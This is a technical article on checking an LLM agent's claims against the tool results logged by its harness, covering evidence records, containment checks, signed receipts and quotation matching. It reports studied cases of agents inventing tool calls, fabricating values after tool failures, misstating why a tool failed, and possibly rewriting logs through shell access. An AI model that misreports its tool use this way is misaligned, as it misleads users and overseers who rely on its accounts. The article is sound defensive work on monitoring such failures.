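# Checking an LLM agent's claims against what its tools returned

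## What it means for a claim to be grounded in a tool result

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results before it answers. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a file reader, a database query or a calculator. People use agents to research companies, sort email, repair code and prepare reports. The agent usually reports what it found and did in prose, which can read well but differ from what the tools returned. Software can detect many, but not all, of these differences.

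Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The harness also builds the context, the text the model receives at a particular step.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks how a company's revenue changed in the third quarter. The harness sends the model a context containing the question, some instructions and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open a web page itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other code carries out. This request, the tool call, contains the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is a page fetcher, and its argument is the address of the company's results announcement.

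The harness runs the call, adds the text it receives (the tool result) to the context, and calls the model again. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model's response stops with the reason "tool_use", and the application sends back a "tool_result". The model may then request another tool or end the loop by writing its answer.

An invented example will serve from here on. At 10:02 the harness fetches the announcement and receives result R1:

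> Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million, down 3% from $4.97 million a year earlier.

The run has now produced an evidence record, which is the harness's log of every tool call and the exact text it showed the model, and a draft written by the model. Nothing in the loop forces the draft to agree with the record. In an example from vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a post from an open-source project for running language models, a tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers that it dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. A user who sees that the agent consulted a tool has, if anything, more reason to believe the wrong answer.

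A claim is one checkable statement in the draft: a quotation, a value, a finding or a report of an action. It is grounded when a tool result in the evidence record supports it.

### Four claims about one result

The draft written from R1 makes four claims.

| | Claim in the draft | What R1 contains | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million" (as a quotation) | The same words in the same order | Yes |
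| (b) | Revenue grew 3%. | "down 3%" | No: R1 contradicts it |
| (c) | Revenue fell by $150,000. | Both revenue figures, but not the difference | Yes, by subtraction |
| (d) | The company expects a recovery. | Nothing about the outlook | No |

Claims (b) and (c) are the instructive ones, because a plain text search gets both of them wrong. A search for "3%" succeeds, yet (b) reverses the direction of the change. A search for "$150,000" fails, yet $4.97 million minus $4.82 million is $0.15 million, and (c) is a correct derivation. (A fussy reader could object that R1 rounds to the nearest $10,000, so that the exact fall lies somewhere between $140,000 and $160,000. "About $150,000" would be safer.)

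Gurram (2026) measured the effect of the second error in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, by testing a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number found in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this rule fired 62 times, but only about a quarter of those cases were tasks that the unmonitored agent got wrong. More than half of all the agent's answers were wrong, so withholding answers at random would have caught wrong ones at a higher rate. The rule did badly partly because it also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

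Before testing a sentence, it helps to know how it relates to its source. *TRACER* (2026) labels each sentence of an answer with the tool result it cites, the exact span of evidence and one of three relations: quotation, compression or inference. Claim (a) has to match R1 exactly because it is a quotation, while claim (c), an inference, has to follow from R1.

The agent read nothing that predicted a recovery, so a reader who takes claim (d) for a finding has been misled about its source. The claim may well be true, as the company's chief executive may have predicted a recovery that same morning.

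### Five questions about a claim

"Is this claim backed by the tools?" runs together five questions that need different methods.

1. Did the call happen?
2. Does the text occur in the result?
3. Does the text support the claim?
4. Is the result still current?
5. Is the source right?

Code can answer question 1 from the evidence record alone. Agents do report the results of calls that never ran. In Gurram's tests of 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, this happened in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness caused most of these failures. Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed call, and in 462 of them the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in a single output, and the harness accepted the answer and discarded the call. The models are now old, and the rates are specific to that harness. For example, Qwen2.5-14B issued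 calls in 61% of runs there and in 93.5% through its native calling interface.

When an agent claims to have completed an action, a logged call may not be enough to support the claim. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

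Code should also handle question 2. A containment check tests whether a string occurs in a recorded tool result, usually after normalisation, which rewrites both texts to a common form so that differences such as curly quotation marks or doubled spaces don't prevent a match. The check gives the same verdict every time and takes almost no compute. It passes (a), but it can't determine whether "3%" means up or down.

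Checking support (question 3) can require judgement, though less often than one might expect. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades finished agent runs and sorts claims by type. Code compares an exact claim, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. A separate model call judges an interpretive claim, such as the reason a report gives for considering February's spending too high. That call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so that earlier reasoning is less likely to sway it. If the system cannot retrieve a claim's source, the claim fails without a model call. Code can also check arithmetic, as (c) shows.

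Support also differs from influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a tool output can shape a decision without justifying it. R1 was in the context when the model wrote (d) and may even have prompted it, but a log that proves this is not evidence that R1 supports (d).

For question 4, code can work out the age of a result, or fetch the page again and compare the two texts. If the company corrects its announcement at 11:00, a draft delivered at noon is out of date even though it quotes R1 faithfully. Code can't decide how old is too old, so a person has to set the limit for each kind of data. A share price may be stale within a minute, while a quarterly figure can stay current for years.

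### Why a grounded claim can be false

Comparing the draft with the evidence record cannot answer question 5. If the company's announcement has the wrong revenue figure, claim (a) is grounded but false. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, reports that 1.3% of the claims a checking system had labelled "fully verified" were incorrect, mostly because the tool's own output contained an error.

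A tool can also return data that is accurate but incomplete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, broke tools on purpose and graded the agents' answers against known correct ones. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the full table came to $48,750. Every number it added came from the tool result, but the total did not cover all the rows. Across the study, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with such partial results, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system refused permission to read the file and returned an error message, which is hard to mistake for data.

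Some tool results contain no usable evidence. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model tool results that had the status "ok" but a corrupted, redacted, outdated or missing value. If a tool returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance, a model may report that as the balance, and a containment check would pass the answer because the string appears in the result. With an ordinary deployment prompt, gemini-2.5-flash misreported 45.3% of the redacted results and none of the results that openly declared an error.

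A claim can accurately report a tool result and still not answer the user's question. Gurram intercepted the first tool call in a run and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as London with Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and in most of the tasks that turned from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. If the agent copies Manchester's temperature correctly, its claim is grounded but doesn't answer a question about London. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for agents' actions in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They treat hallucinated actions, which rest on invented or misread context, as a subset of wrong actions, since poor planning or missing knowledge also causes mistakes. Checks against the record address only the hallucinated actions.

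### How drafts misreport their tools

Basu sorts misreports into six kinds. Applied to the revenue example, they look like this.

| Misreport | Example | What the harness compares |
|---|---|---|
| Invented call | The draft describes a search of regulatory filings that never ran | The claimed call with the log of calls |
| Altered value | Revenue of $4.28 million | The value with the same field or sentence in R1 |
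| Wrong count | "Five announcements", when a search returned three | The count with the number of items returned |
| Inference stated as fact | "Management is worried about demand" | The wording with what the passage actually states |
| "Nothing found" when something was | "No figure for the previous year is available" | The claimed absence with the content of the result |
| Source never opened | A citation of an annual report that the agent did not fetch | The cited address with the log of fetches |

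To test a system built on signed receipts for each tool call, Basu planted these errors in otherwise correct responses. The system caught 94.2% of the invented calls, 82.3% of the inferences stated as fact and 78.4% of the sources never opened. Basu concedes that planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself, so the detection rates may be lower in real use. The ordering is easier to believe, because an invented call can be found by checking the log, whereas an inference stated as fact has to be recognised from its wording.

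Sethi and colleagues add another kind to the list, in which the tool fails and the agent blames something else. For example, the agent says it can't access account balances, when the tool does read balances and the service had returned garbage. The agent gives the user no false value, but it invents the reason for the failure.

### The order of the checks

A harness should first run the checks that need little compute and give certain results, then use a model for what remains. Kaynar and colleagues learned this from an early version of their monitor, which asked a second LLM whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. Their replacement uses code to look for the answer's main values in the tool outputs. It recomputes totals, averages and counts before vetoing anything, so that it doesn't reject correct derived values, and it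 sends only the remaining cases to a model. Together with supervision during the run, this monitor cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

Their cascade would still let (b) through, because it vetoes an answer only when none of the answer's main values appears anywhere, and its final model call checks only whether the answer has drifted from the question. It would not reliably catch the truncated total either, because recomputing from half the rows gives the same $32,000. To handle all four claims, a harness therefore also needs a support check, which judges whether a passage, read in context, backs the claim that cites it. The sequence is then as follows.

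1. Look up the cited call in the evidence record. Claim (d) fails here if the draft gives no source for it.
2. Search the cited result for each quotation. Claim (a) passes.
3. Search for values, and try to recompute any that are missing before rejecting them. Claim (c) passes. The "3%" in (b) turns up, which settles only that the number exists.
4. Send the remaining claims, each with its passage, to the support check. Claim (b) fails, and so does (d) if the draft cites R1 for it.
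5. Compare the age of each result behind a surviving claim with the limit for that kind of data, and fetch the page again where the limit has passed.

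## Keeping a record of what each tool returned

All of these checks use the evidence record, so they can be no more reliable than that record. The harness should write one entry per tool call, as it runs the call, and the model should not be able to edit the entries. An entry for R1 could look like this.

| Field | Entry for R1 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | R1 | A claim can name the result it rests on |
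| Tool | Page fetcher | Tells an opened page from a search |
| Arguments | The address of the results announcement | Reveals a call about the wrong page, city or customer |
| Raw output | The announcement's HTML, as the server sent it | What the tool produced |
| Shown text | "Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million, down 3% from $4.97 million a year earlier." | What the model could have read |
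| Hashes | SHA-256 values of the raw output and the shown text | Reveal later changes to either text |
| Time | The date, and 10:02 | Code can work out the result's age |
| Status | Complete | Says whether the result can carry a claim at all |

A hash is a short string that code computes from a text. If a single character of the text changes, the hash no longer matches. The harness also has to keep the text itself, because a hash can't be searched for a quotation.

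Wang and colleagues would also record the tool's schema, which describes the arguments it accepts, and the later steps that used its result. Those steps haven't happened yet when the harness runs the call, but it can add them to the record once the draft cites R1.

The harness should set the status to "complete", "truncated", "empty" or "error" based on the tool's response, never on the model's account of it. An agent may write "the search found no announcements" if the result was empty, but it may only write that the search failed if the tool returned an error.

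Recording only "error" is too coarse for tools that change something. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy program that passes messages between an agent and its tools and records them. It distinguishes between calls that a tool rejected before running them (because of an invalid argument, for example), calls that ran and failed, and calls during which the tool crashed. If a payment tool rejects its arguments, no money has moved, but if it crashes halfway, someone has to check the account. The proxy logs unfamiliar errors as calls that ran and failed, so that they can't support a claim of success. Maxwell tested it on 40 calls, ten successful and ten for each kind of failure, and it classified all of them correctly.

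### What the tool produced and what the model read

A harness usually changes a tool's output before passing it to the model. A page fetcher strips the HTML, and many harnesses shorten long results. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes an optional limit on the length of each tool result in Docker's agent software. When a result exceeds the limit, the software keeps the beginning and the end and replaces the middle with a marker. Docker counts a token as about four characters, so a limit of 2,000 tokens would cut a build log from 40,000 characters to roughly 8,000. If the only useful error message was in the part removed, the model would not receive it even though the tool had returned it.

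Suppose the revenue announcement were much longer, and the harness had cut a paragraph in which the chief executive predicts a recovery before showing the text to the agent. The agent writes claim (d), "The company expects a recovery". The agent was guessing, but a checker would find support for the claim in the raw output and would have to search the shown text to see that the agent had none.

The opposite mistake can also happen, because harnesses add text to what tools return. If the harness prints "Page retrieved successfully" above R1 and the agent quotes that as the company's statement, the quotation appears in the shown text but not in the announcement. A quotation from a source should therefore appear in both the shown text and the raw version, after code has removed the markup from the raw version. The record must also keep the shown text after the harness clears it from the context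 to save room.

Having both versions also helps with repairs. When a figure appears in the raw output but not in the text shown to the model, the developer should check the harness before the model.

### How a tool's wording can mislead

A tool's formatter is the code that turns its internal result into text for the model. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied the formatters of a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. One of the assistant's tools fetched at most 20 documents per search. The archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920, but the model received the text "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that tells the user there are 20 documents from 1920 is wrong, even though it has repeated the tool's output accurately.

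Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each of the four omissions in the table below. Each case had two wordings of the same result, one that left out the information and one that included it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each responded five times to each wording of every case, giving 1,200 answers in total. Jeffries used eight of the cases to tune the grading and calculated the agents' error rates from the other 32.

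Jeffries also tested verifiers, models that judged whether the tool output supported an answer. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each of the 40 cases and changed only the tool's wording.

| What the formatter left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim: incomplete wording | Repaired wording | Verifiers accepting the false answer: incomplete wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
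| How much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| How many matches existed | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

A second model that reads the same incomplete text as the agent is not much of a safeguard. Jeffries had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers that agents had written about search limits and match counts. The verifiers accepted the answer in 88 of 92 judgements when asked whether the tool output supported it, and in 90 of 92 when asked whether it was correct. After Jeffries added the missing facts, acceptances fell to 56 for support and to none for correctness.

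Clearer wording did little to stop agents from confusing identifiers. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. Even when the output labelled a number as a document number, agents gave it to users as a scan number. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the difference. For example, a harness could store each identifier with its type and reject any scan request that uses a document number.

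The experiment has three limits. The repaired wordings contained instructions as well as facts (in one case, an instruction not to report a term as absent), so the effect of the facts alone is unknown. The agents couldn't make further tool calls to investigate. The cases came from defects Jeffries already knew about, so the rates don't measure how common such defects are.

Storing the raw output would not have solved the problem of the 20 documents, because the tool never fetched the other 4,752. The entry also needs a coverage field, supplied by the tool, that states how many matches exist or how much text the tool searched. Coverage also affects whether an empty result is good evidence that a term is absent. Another tool in the same system searched only the first 1,000,000 characters of a transcript, but when it found nothing, it reported "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had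 longer transcripts, and in seven of them at least one word first appeared beyond the limit. An agent that searched for such a word would have received an empty result and wrongly reported that the document didn't contain it.

A developer can find these faults in the code, though a harness can't detect them from the output. Jeffries wrote a prompt for having a coding agent compare what each formatter prints with what the tool does. In Hermes, an open-source agent system, the coding agent found a file search that cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut, so a harness would log those results as complete.

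### Search snippets and opened pages

A web search typically returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. An agent can cite an address from that list without opening the page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents mainly cite addresses that their searches returned, and that only 1–2% of their citations were hallucinated. Most cited pages therefore exist, but the agent may not have read them. The harness can check this by looking in the record for a fetch of the same address.

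Suppose a search returns the snippet "Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million", but the sentence on the page continues "excluding the division sold in August". The snippet is good evidence that the search tool returned those words for that address, and an agent may quote them if it says that they come from a search result. It may not cite the snippet as evidence of what the page as a whole says or leaves out. For those claims it has to open the page, and it can call something absent only if the entry's status is "complete" and its coverage extends to the whole page.

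*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a test of whether a source document supports the entire snippet that a research agent extracted from it. A snippet that fails is labeled "snippet missing context". A harness could apply this test to search results, but it would have to fetch the page first, and the agent might as well then read the page instead of the snippet.

Snippets can still be a good way to search. *CORE* (2026), a research harness, shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each passage and lets it expand the surrounding text. In tests with three models on three benchmarks, it answered more accurately than two other research systems, though the tests used fixed text collections rather than the live web. Each expansion shows the model new text, so each needs its own entry in the record.

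### Signed receipts in NabaOS

Basu's system, NabaOS, turns each entry into a signed receipt and asks the model to label its own claims. It works in six steps.

1. The user makes a request, such as "Check my email for messages from Alice".
2. The harness runs the tool and writes a receipt. This holds an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and the raw output, the number of results, some extracted facts, the time and the duration. The harness signs it with an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key.
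3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. An instruction tells it to tag each factual claim with the kind of source it has and the receipt it relies on.
4. The model writes its answer and the tags.
5. Code looks up each receipt, verifies its signature and checks the claim according to its tag.
6. The user sees the answer with trust levels that range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

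Code written for each tool extracts the facts from fields such as senders, prices and dates. This suits an email search, which returns structured data. But R1 is a sentence, so a developer would have to write code that finds the revenue in it and, to catch claim (b), the direction of the change.

Basu takes the tags from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source. If the model tags a claim as direct tool output, the code compares it with the extracted facts and the result count. A claim that nothing was found passes only if the count is zero, and a claim tagged as coming from an outside source passes only if the log contains a fetch. For an inference, the code only checks that the premises exist, so "revenue fell by $150,000" and "revenue fell by $1.5 million" would both pass as inferences from R1.

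The scheme also depends on the model tagging its responses correctly. About 92% of responses from Claude, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models included the tags. NabaOS treats a response without tags as entirely ungrounded, which is safe but unhelpful to the user. If the model tags an inference as direct output, the code falls back on a less reliable comparison with the extracted facts.

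Basu's benchmark has 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. 600 are clean and 1,200 contain a planted error, with 200 for each of the six kinds of misreport described earlier. NabaOS caught 94.2% of the invented calls, 91.3% of the false claims that nothing was found and 87.6% of the wrong counts. Basu compared NabaOS with four other methods.

| Method | Planted errors caught | Clean responses flagged | Added time |
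|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |
| Classifier trained on features of the response | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Similarity between each claim and the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Asking the model twice and comparing the answers | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Pattern matching | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |

NabaOS's results also varied little between languages, from 92.8% in English to 88.7% in Chinese, while the classifier's fell from 72.4% to 55.1%. A receipt holds the same counts and fields whatever language the answer is in. Basu attributes the small drop in Chinese to the code sometimes misreading large numbers, which Chinese groups by ten thousands.

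The overall figure of 91% does not quite match the detailed results. The six kinds of error are equally common, and their detection rates average 87.2%, while the rates for the four languages average 90.8%. Both averages describe the same 1,200 responses, so they should agree. The difference doesn't affect the ranking of the methods, but it means the overall figure is only precise enough to report as "about 90%".

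A bigger weakness is that the planted errors match the receipt's fields. Basu altered counts, and the receipt stores a count. The benchmark has no category for subtly misleading paraphrases, although Basu lists them among the distortions that a receipt may miss. It is also unclear why 5.8% of the invented calls escaped detection. Basu planted them by inserting identifiers that did not exist in the tool outputs, and a lookup should catch every one of those.

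### Whether the record needs signatures

In Basu's printed formula, the receipt's signature covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count invalidates the signature. Under this formula, someone who could edit a stored receipt could change the count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still verify. Basu's software may do better than the formula. Signing the whole receipt, with its fields in a fixed order, would fix the problem. Maxwell's software writes its receipts in a fixed order, and it rejected all 200 that Maxwell altered in a test.

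The model could not exploit this gap, because it can't edit receipts. But that makes the signature's purpose unclear. If the harness keeps the log and the model can only produce text, an ordinary lookup will catch an agent that cites a call R7 which never ran, because the log has no R7. The model may print a convincing signature next to its claim, but the code doesn't need to read it. Nearly everything useful in NabaOS, including its detection of wrong counts, comes from comparing the answer with a log that the model can't write to.

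Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use no secret key. They trust the program that records the run and use plain SHA-256 hashes to tie each claim in the answer to the exact passage it cites, the calls that came before it and the version of the source. When they swapped these parts between claims, runs and sources, their checks detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. For swapped claims, the linked hashes detected 99.2%, compared with only 22.7% for a citation and a separate log that shared a run identifier. A harness therefore benefits a good deal from recording which passage of which result each claim cites. As Hu and colleagues make clear, these integrity checks don't establish whether the passage supports the claim.

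Plain hashes don't protect a log from an attacker who can rewrite it, because the attacker can also compute a new hash for each changed entry. A coding agent with shell access may be able to do this. Maxwell therefore runs the recorder as a separate process and removes the signing key from the settings it passes to the tools. If the key is stored on disk, the recorder should run under its own user account, since the agent could otherwise read the key file. Each log entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can reorder entries unnoticed.

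Signatures also help when an outsider has to check the log. An HMAC doesn't suit this, because the key that verifies a receipt can also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this problem because the operator signs with a private key and anyone can verify with the public one. The IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), one author's draft rather than an agreed internet standard, proposes such receipts because an operator can alter or omit log entries. But an operator with the private key could still sign a false entry or leave one out. The receipts also exclude raw requests and prompts to protect sensitive data, so they can't replace a record that code has to search for quotations.

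Developers should not assume that their model provider signs these records. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' thinking blocks so that its interface can recognise them later, while AWS Bedrock logs calls without signing each one. The harness still has to record what the tool returned, because a signed thinking block shows only what the model produced.

### Receipts in use at ZeroClaw

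ZeroClaw, an agent runtime, uses a version of Basu's receipts. According to ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts*, the software creates a key when it starts and keeps it only in memory. After each call, it uses the key to compute an HMAC over the tool's name, the arguments, the full result and the time, which takes less than a millisecond. Including the full result avoids the gap in Basu's formula. The software then appends the receipt to the tool result, where the model can read it and repeat it to the user.

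A restart replaces the key, so no one can verify the earlier receipts afterward. ZeroClaw Labs lists a permanent database of receipts as planned. For a developer checking last week's report, an unsigned log of the tool results would be more useful than these receipts.

ZeroClaw Labs claims that the model can't invent a tool result, because the runtime detects the mismatch. Its list of shipped features includes creating, logging and displaying receipts, but not automatically checking the reply. In one example, the agent reports 16°C in Istanbul and the weather tool's receipt appears underneath. If the model had written 26°C, the same genuine receipt could have appeared under the wrong temperature. To catch the error, code would have to fetch the original result from a log and compare the two numbers. The user can't do this because they have neither the result nor the key.

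A valid receipt shows only that the recorder received a particular output from a particular call. As Maxwell points out, if a tool falsely reports success, that report still gets a properly signed receipt.

A missing receipt also doesn't prove that the agent invented a call. If an agent has its own shell, it can fetch a page without going through Maxwell's proxy. ZeroClaw's replies leave out the receipts for tasks that run in the background. Unless every tool call has to pass through the recorder, the harness should report a failed lookup as "no recorded call", not as an invented call.

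## Checking that a quotation occurs in the record

Once the harness has found the call that a quotation cites, it can search the result for the quoted words. Code does this better than a second model. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a test in which an agent running GPT-5, with access to legal databases, looked for errors planted in US legal briefs. Some were misquotations that replaced one or two words with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". The agent caught 95.2% of the misquotations. A string comparison against the text of the cited decision would catch all of them, because the changed words would not match.

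The harness first has to identify the quotations in the draft. The model can list each one in a separate field, with the identifier of the call it came from. This is more reliable than collecting everything between quotation marks, because writers also put quotation marks around titles and slang. *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*, a post from Vaquill, which sells legal research software, describes such a field. Vaquill also checks any Markdown blockquotes in the finished answer, since readers take an indented block for someone's exact words.

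### The containment algorithm

The function below takes a quotation and the result it cites.

```
find_quotation(quotation, result):
    q, _   = normalise(quotation)
    s, map = normalise(result.shown_text)

    if q is shorter than the minimum length:
        return failure("too short")

    hits = every position where q occurs in s,
           starting and ending at the edge of a word or number

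    if hits is empty:
        return failure("not found")

    return, for each hit:
        result.id,
        map[hit].start,
        map[hit + length(q) - 1].end
```

Normalising changes the length of a text, for example by turning the five characters of `&amp;` into one. The map therefore stores, for each character of the normalised text, where the original characters begin and end. The harness can use these positions to highlight the passage for a reader or pass the sentences around it to the support check.

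Without the condition about edges, "profitable in the third quarter" would match a source containing "unprofitable in the third quarter", and "revenue of $4.8" would match "revenue of $4.82 million". The code has to treat a decimal point between two digits, or a minus sign before a number, as part of the number.

Claim (a) quotes R1 as "Revenue for the third quarter was $4.82 million". Suppose the model typed a non-breaking space before "million". Normalisation replaces it with an ordinary space, as in R1, and the search finds the 47-character quotation at the start of R1. The next character is a comma, so the match ends at a word boundary, and the function returns R1 with the positions 0 and 47.

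If one digit differs, so that the quotation reads "$4.92 million", the first 37 characters still match R1, but the next is a 9 where R1 has an 8. No other position matches, so the function returns "not found".

American writers put a comma or full stop inside the closing quotation mark even if the source has none there, so the code should ignore either mark at the end of a quotation. Programs count positions in different ways. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to software discussed below, gives positions in bytes and warns that "é" is one character but two bytes. If one program stores byte positions and another reads them as character positions, every highlight after the first accented letter will be slightly misplaced.

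### Which differences to remove

A quotation can differ from its source in many ways even when the wording is the same. The table lists the common differences, with a rewrite for each and the mistake that an overly broad rewrite would cause.

| Difference | Example | Rewrite | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode forms | "é" stored as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | Use the single character | Flattening superscripts, which turns 10⁵ into 105 |
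| Quotation marks | Curly or straight | Make them straight | Straightening them before parsing JSON |
| Dashes | Hyphen, en dash, em dash or minus sign | Use a hyphen | Deleting them, which turns −3% into 3% |
| Spaces | Double, non-breaking or a line break | Use one ordinary space | Deleting them, which turns "1 1/2" into "11/2" |
| Line-break hyphens | "reve-" on one line and "nue" on the next | Join the letters | Joining digits, which turns "10-" and "15" into 1015 |
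| HTML entities | `&amp;` for "&" | Decode once | Decoding twice, which changes text about HTML itself |
| JSON escapes | `\"` for a quotation mark | Parse the JSON | Searching the stored string |
| Markdown | `**$4.82 million**` | Remove the formatting marks | Removing the marks around struck-out text |

As an example of the last row, a page might show $4.97 million struck out and $4.82 million beside it. A converter that drops the strikethrough presents both as current figures, so the agent could quote the withdrawn $4.97 million and still pass the check.

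A hyphen at the end of a line may be part of the word or may only mark the line break. Removing it repairs "reve-nue" but turns "long-term" into "longterm". The harness can search two versions of the result, one with these hyphens removed and one with them kept. A quotation that contains both kinds of hyphen would match neither version, so a more careful search would treat each line-end hyphen as optional.

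The order of the rewrites also matters. The harness should parse JSON first, then decode HTML, remove Markdown and finally normalize characters and spaces. If it straightens curly quotation marks before parsing the JSON, one of them may end a string early.

Vaquill's principle is to remove differences that a typesetter introduced and keep those that an author introduced. This rules out stemming (cutting words to their roots), matching synonyms and removing common words. Removing common words would be especially harmful because many lists of them include "not".

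Two steps in Vaquill's own code don't quite follow this principle. The code applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that turns 10⁵ into 105. It also makes everything lower case, so 5 mW and 5 MW become the same string, although a megawatt is a billion milliwatts. A safer version would use the milder conversion NFC, add separate rules for characters such as ligatures and full-width letters, and ignore case only in a quotation's first letter.

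### An escaping problem in 5.4 million quotations

The form of the text can matter a lot, as one study shows. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction across Tropical Plants* (Wang, 2026) used an LLM to extract traits such as minimum temperature and toxicity for about 410,000 species from short Chinese descriptions. The model had to support each value with an exact quotation.

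Code rejected 1,025,226 candidates because their quotations did not occur in the source. Wang reports this as 9.46% of all candidates, but that total includes 4.06 million cases in which the model offered no value. The check rejected about 15% of the values the model did offer. This is a high rate for a task that only requires copying a short phrase, but it doesn't measure how many of the rejected values were wrong.

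Wang later searched for the stored quotations again and found 4,891,357 of 5,427,588 (90.12%). Wang describes the earlier filter as admitting only exact matches, so the second search should have found them all. The two checks can't have been run on the same text in the same form.

Wang offers two explanations. First, some quotations came from a separate card of structured facts, which the second search did not cover. One trait, a species' status under the CITES treaty on wildlife trade, relied on this card and accounted for 198,840 of the 536,231 failures. Excluding that trait raises the match rate to 93.49%. Second, the search ran on stored JSON, which puts a backslash before each straight quotation mark, so a quotation containing such a mark could not match even if the model had copied it perfectly.

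These explanations are plausible, but they may not account for all the failures. Roughly 246,000 records cite the card. Even if every one of them failed, about 290,000 failures would remain, and Wang doesn't count how many of those came from escaping. Wang reasonably calls 90.12% a lower limit on the share of genuine quotations, but the true share could be anywhere above it.

A harness can avoid this problem by parsing the JSON and searching only the text of the cited field. This also prevents false matches on field names. A search of the raw JSON for "habitat" would succeed for any species with a habitat field, even if the word didn't appear in its description.

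### Ellipses and brackets

When a quotation contains an ellipsis, the harness should first search for the complete string, since the ellipsis may be in the source. If that fails, the harness can split the quotation at the ellipsis and look for the parts in order. It should limit the gap between them, for example by requiring both to be in the same paragraph. Otherwise, a quotation that joins the first words of a report to something on its last page would pass the check.

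A limit on the length of an omission doesn't prevent every misleading quotation. For example, both parts of "Revenue for the third quarter was … $4.97 million" occur in R1, in the right order and only 29 characters apart, but $4.97 million was the previous year's revenue. Requiring longer parts would block this quotation, but also many honest omissions. The harness should instead inspect the omitted text and, if it contains a number, a negation or a word such as "unless" or "except", send the quotation and the full passage to the support check.

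Square brackets in a quotation mark words that the writer has changed. Sources such as Wikipedia also use brackets for their own notes, so the harness should first search for the quotation exactly as written, brackets included.

- **A changed capital**, as in "[T]he parties' dispute". The code removes the brackets and ignores the case of that letter.
- **A comment**, such as "[sic]" or "[emphasis added]". The code removes it.
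- **A replacement**, as in "[The company's] revenue fell", where the source has "Its". The code treats the bracket as a short gap and matches the words on either side.

The search can't verify the words inside a bracketed replacement, because the source doesn't contain them. An agent could write "Revenue for the third quarter was [$5.82 million]" and every word outside the brackets would match. The harness should treat the bracketed words as a separate claim, and should never accept a number or a "not" there just because the surrounding words match.

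### Short and repeated passages

A short quotation can match by accident. "Third quarter" occurs in almost any quarterly announcement, so finding it in R1 shows little. A developer might start with a minimum of five words for English and adjust it after looking at real failures. The minimum shouldn't apply to a complete database field, such as a customer's name, which the harness can compare as a whole.

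A minimum quotation length in characters doesn't transfer between languages. The quotations in Wang's species data average 17 characters, which is about three words in English but can be a whole clause in Chinese.

Sometimes a writer has a good reason to quote one or two words, for example if an executive called the quarter "challenging". The model can then supply the words before and after the quotation in a separate field. The harness searches for the longer string but displays only the quoted part.

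The same field helps with repeated passages. A longer announcement might say "Revenue rose 3% over the year" once under Europe and once under Asia. The quotation is genuine in either case, but a reader who clicks on it needs to reach the right region. If the surrounding words don't show which passage is meant, the function should return both positions, and the support check should cover both passages.

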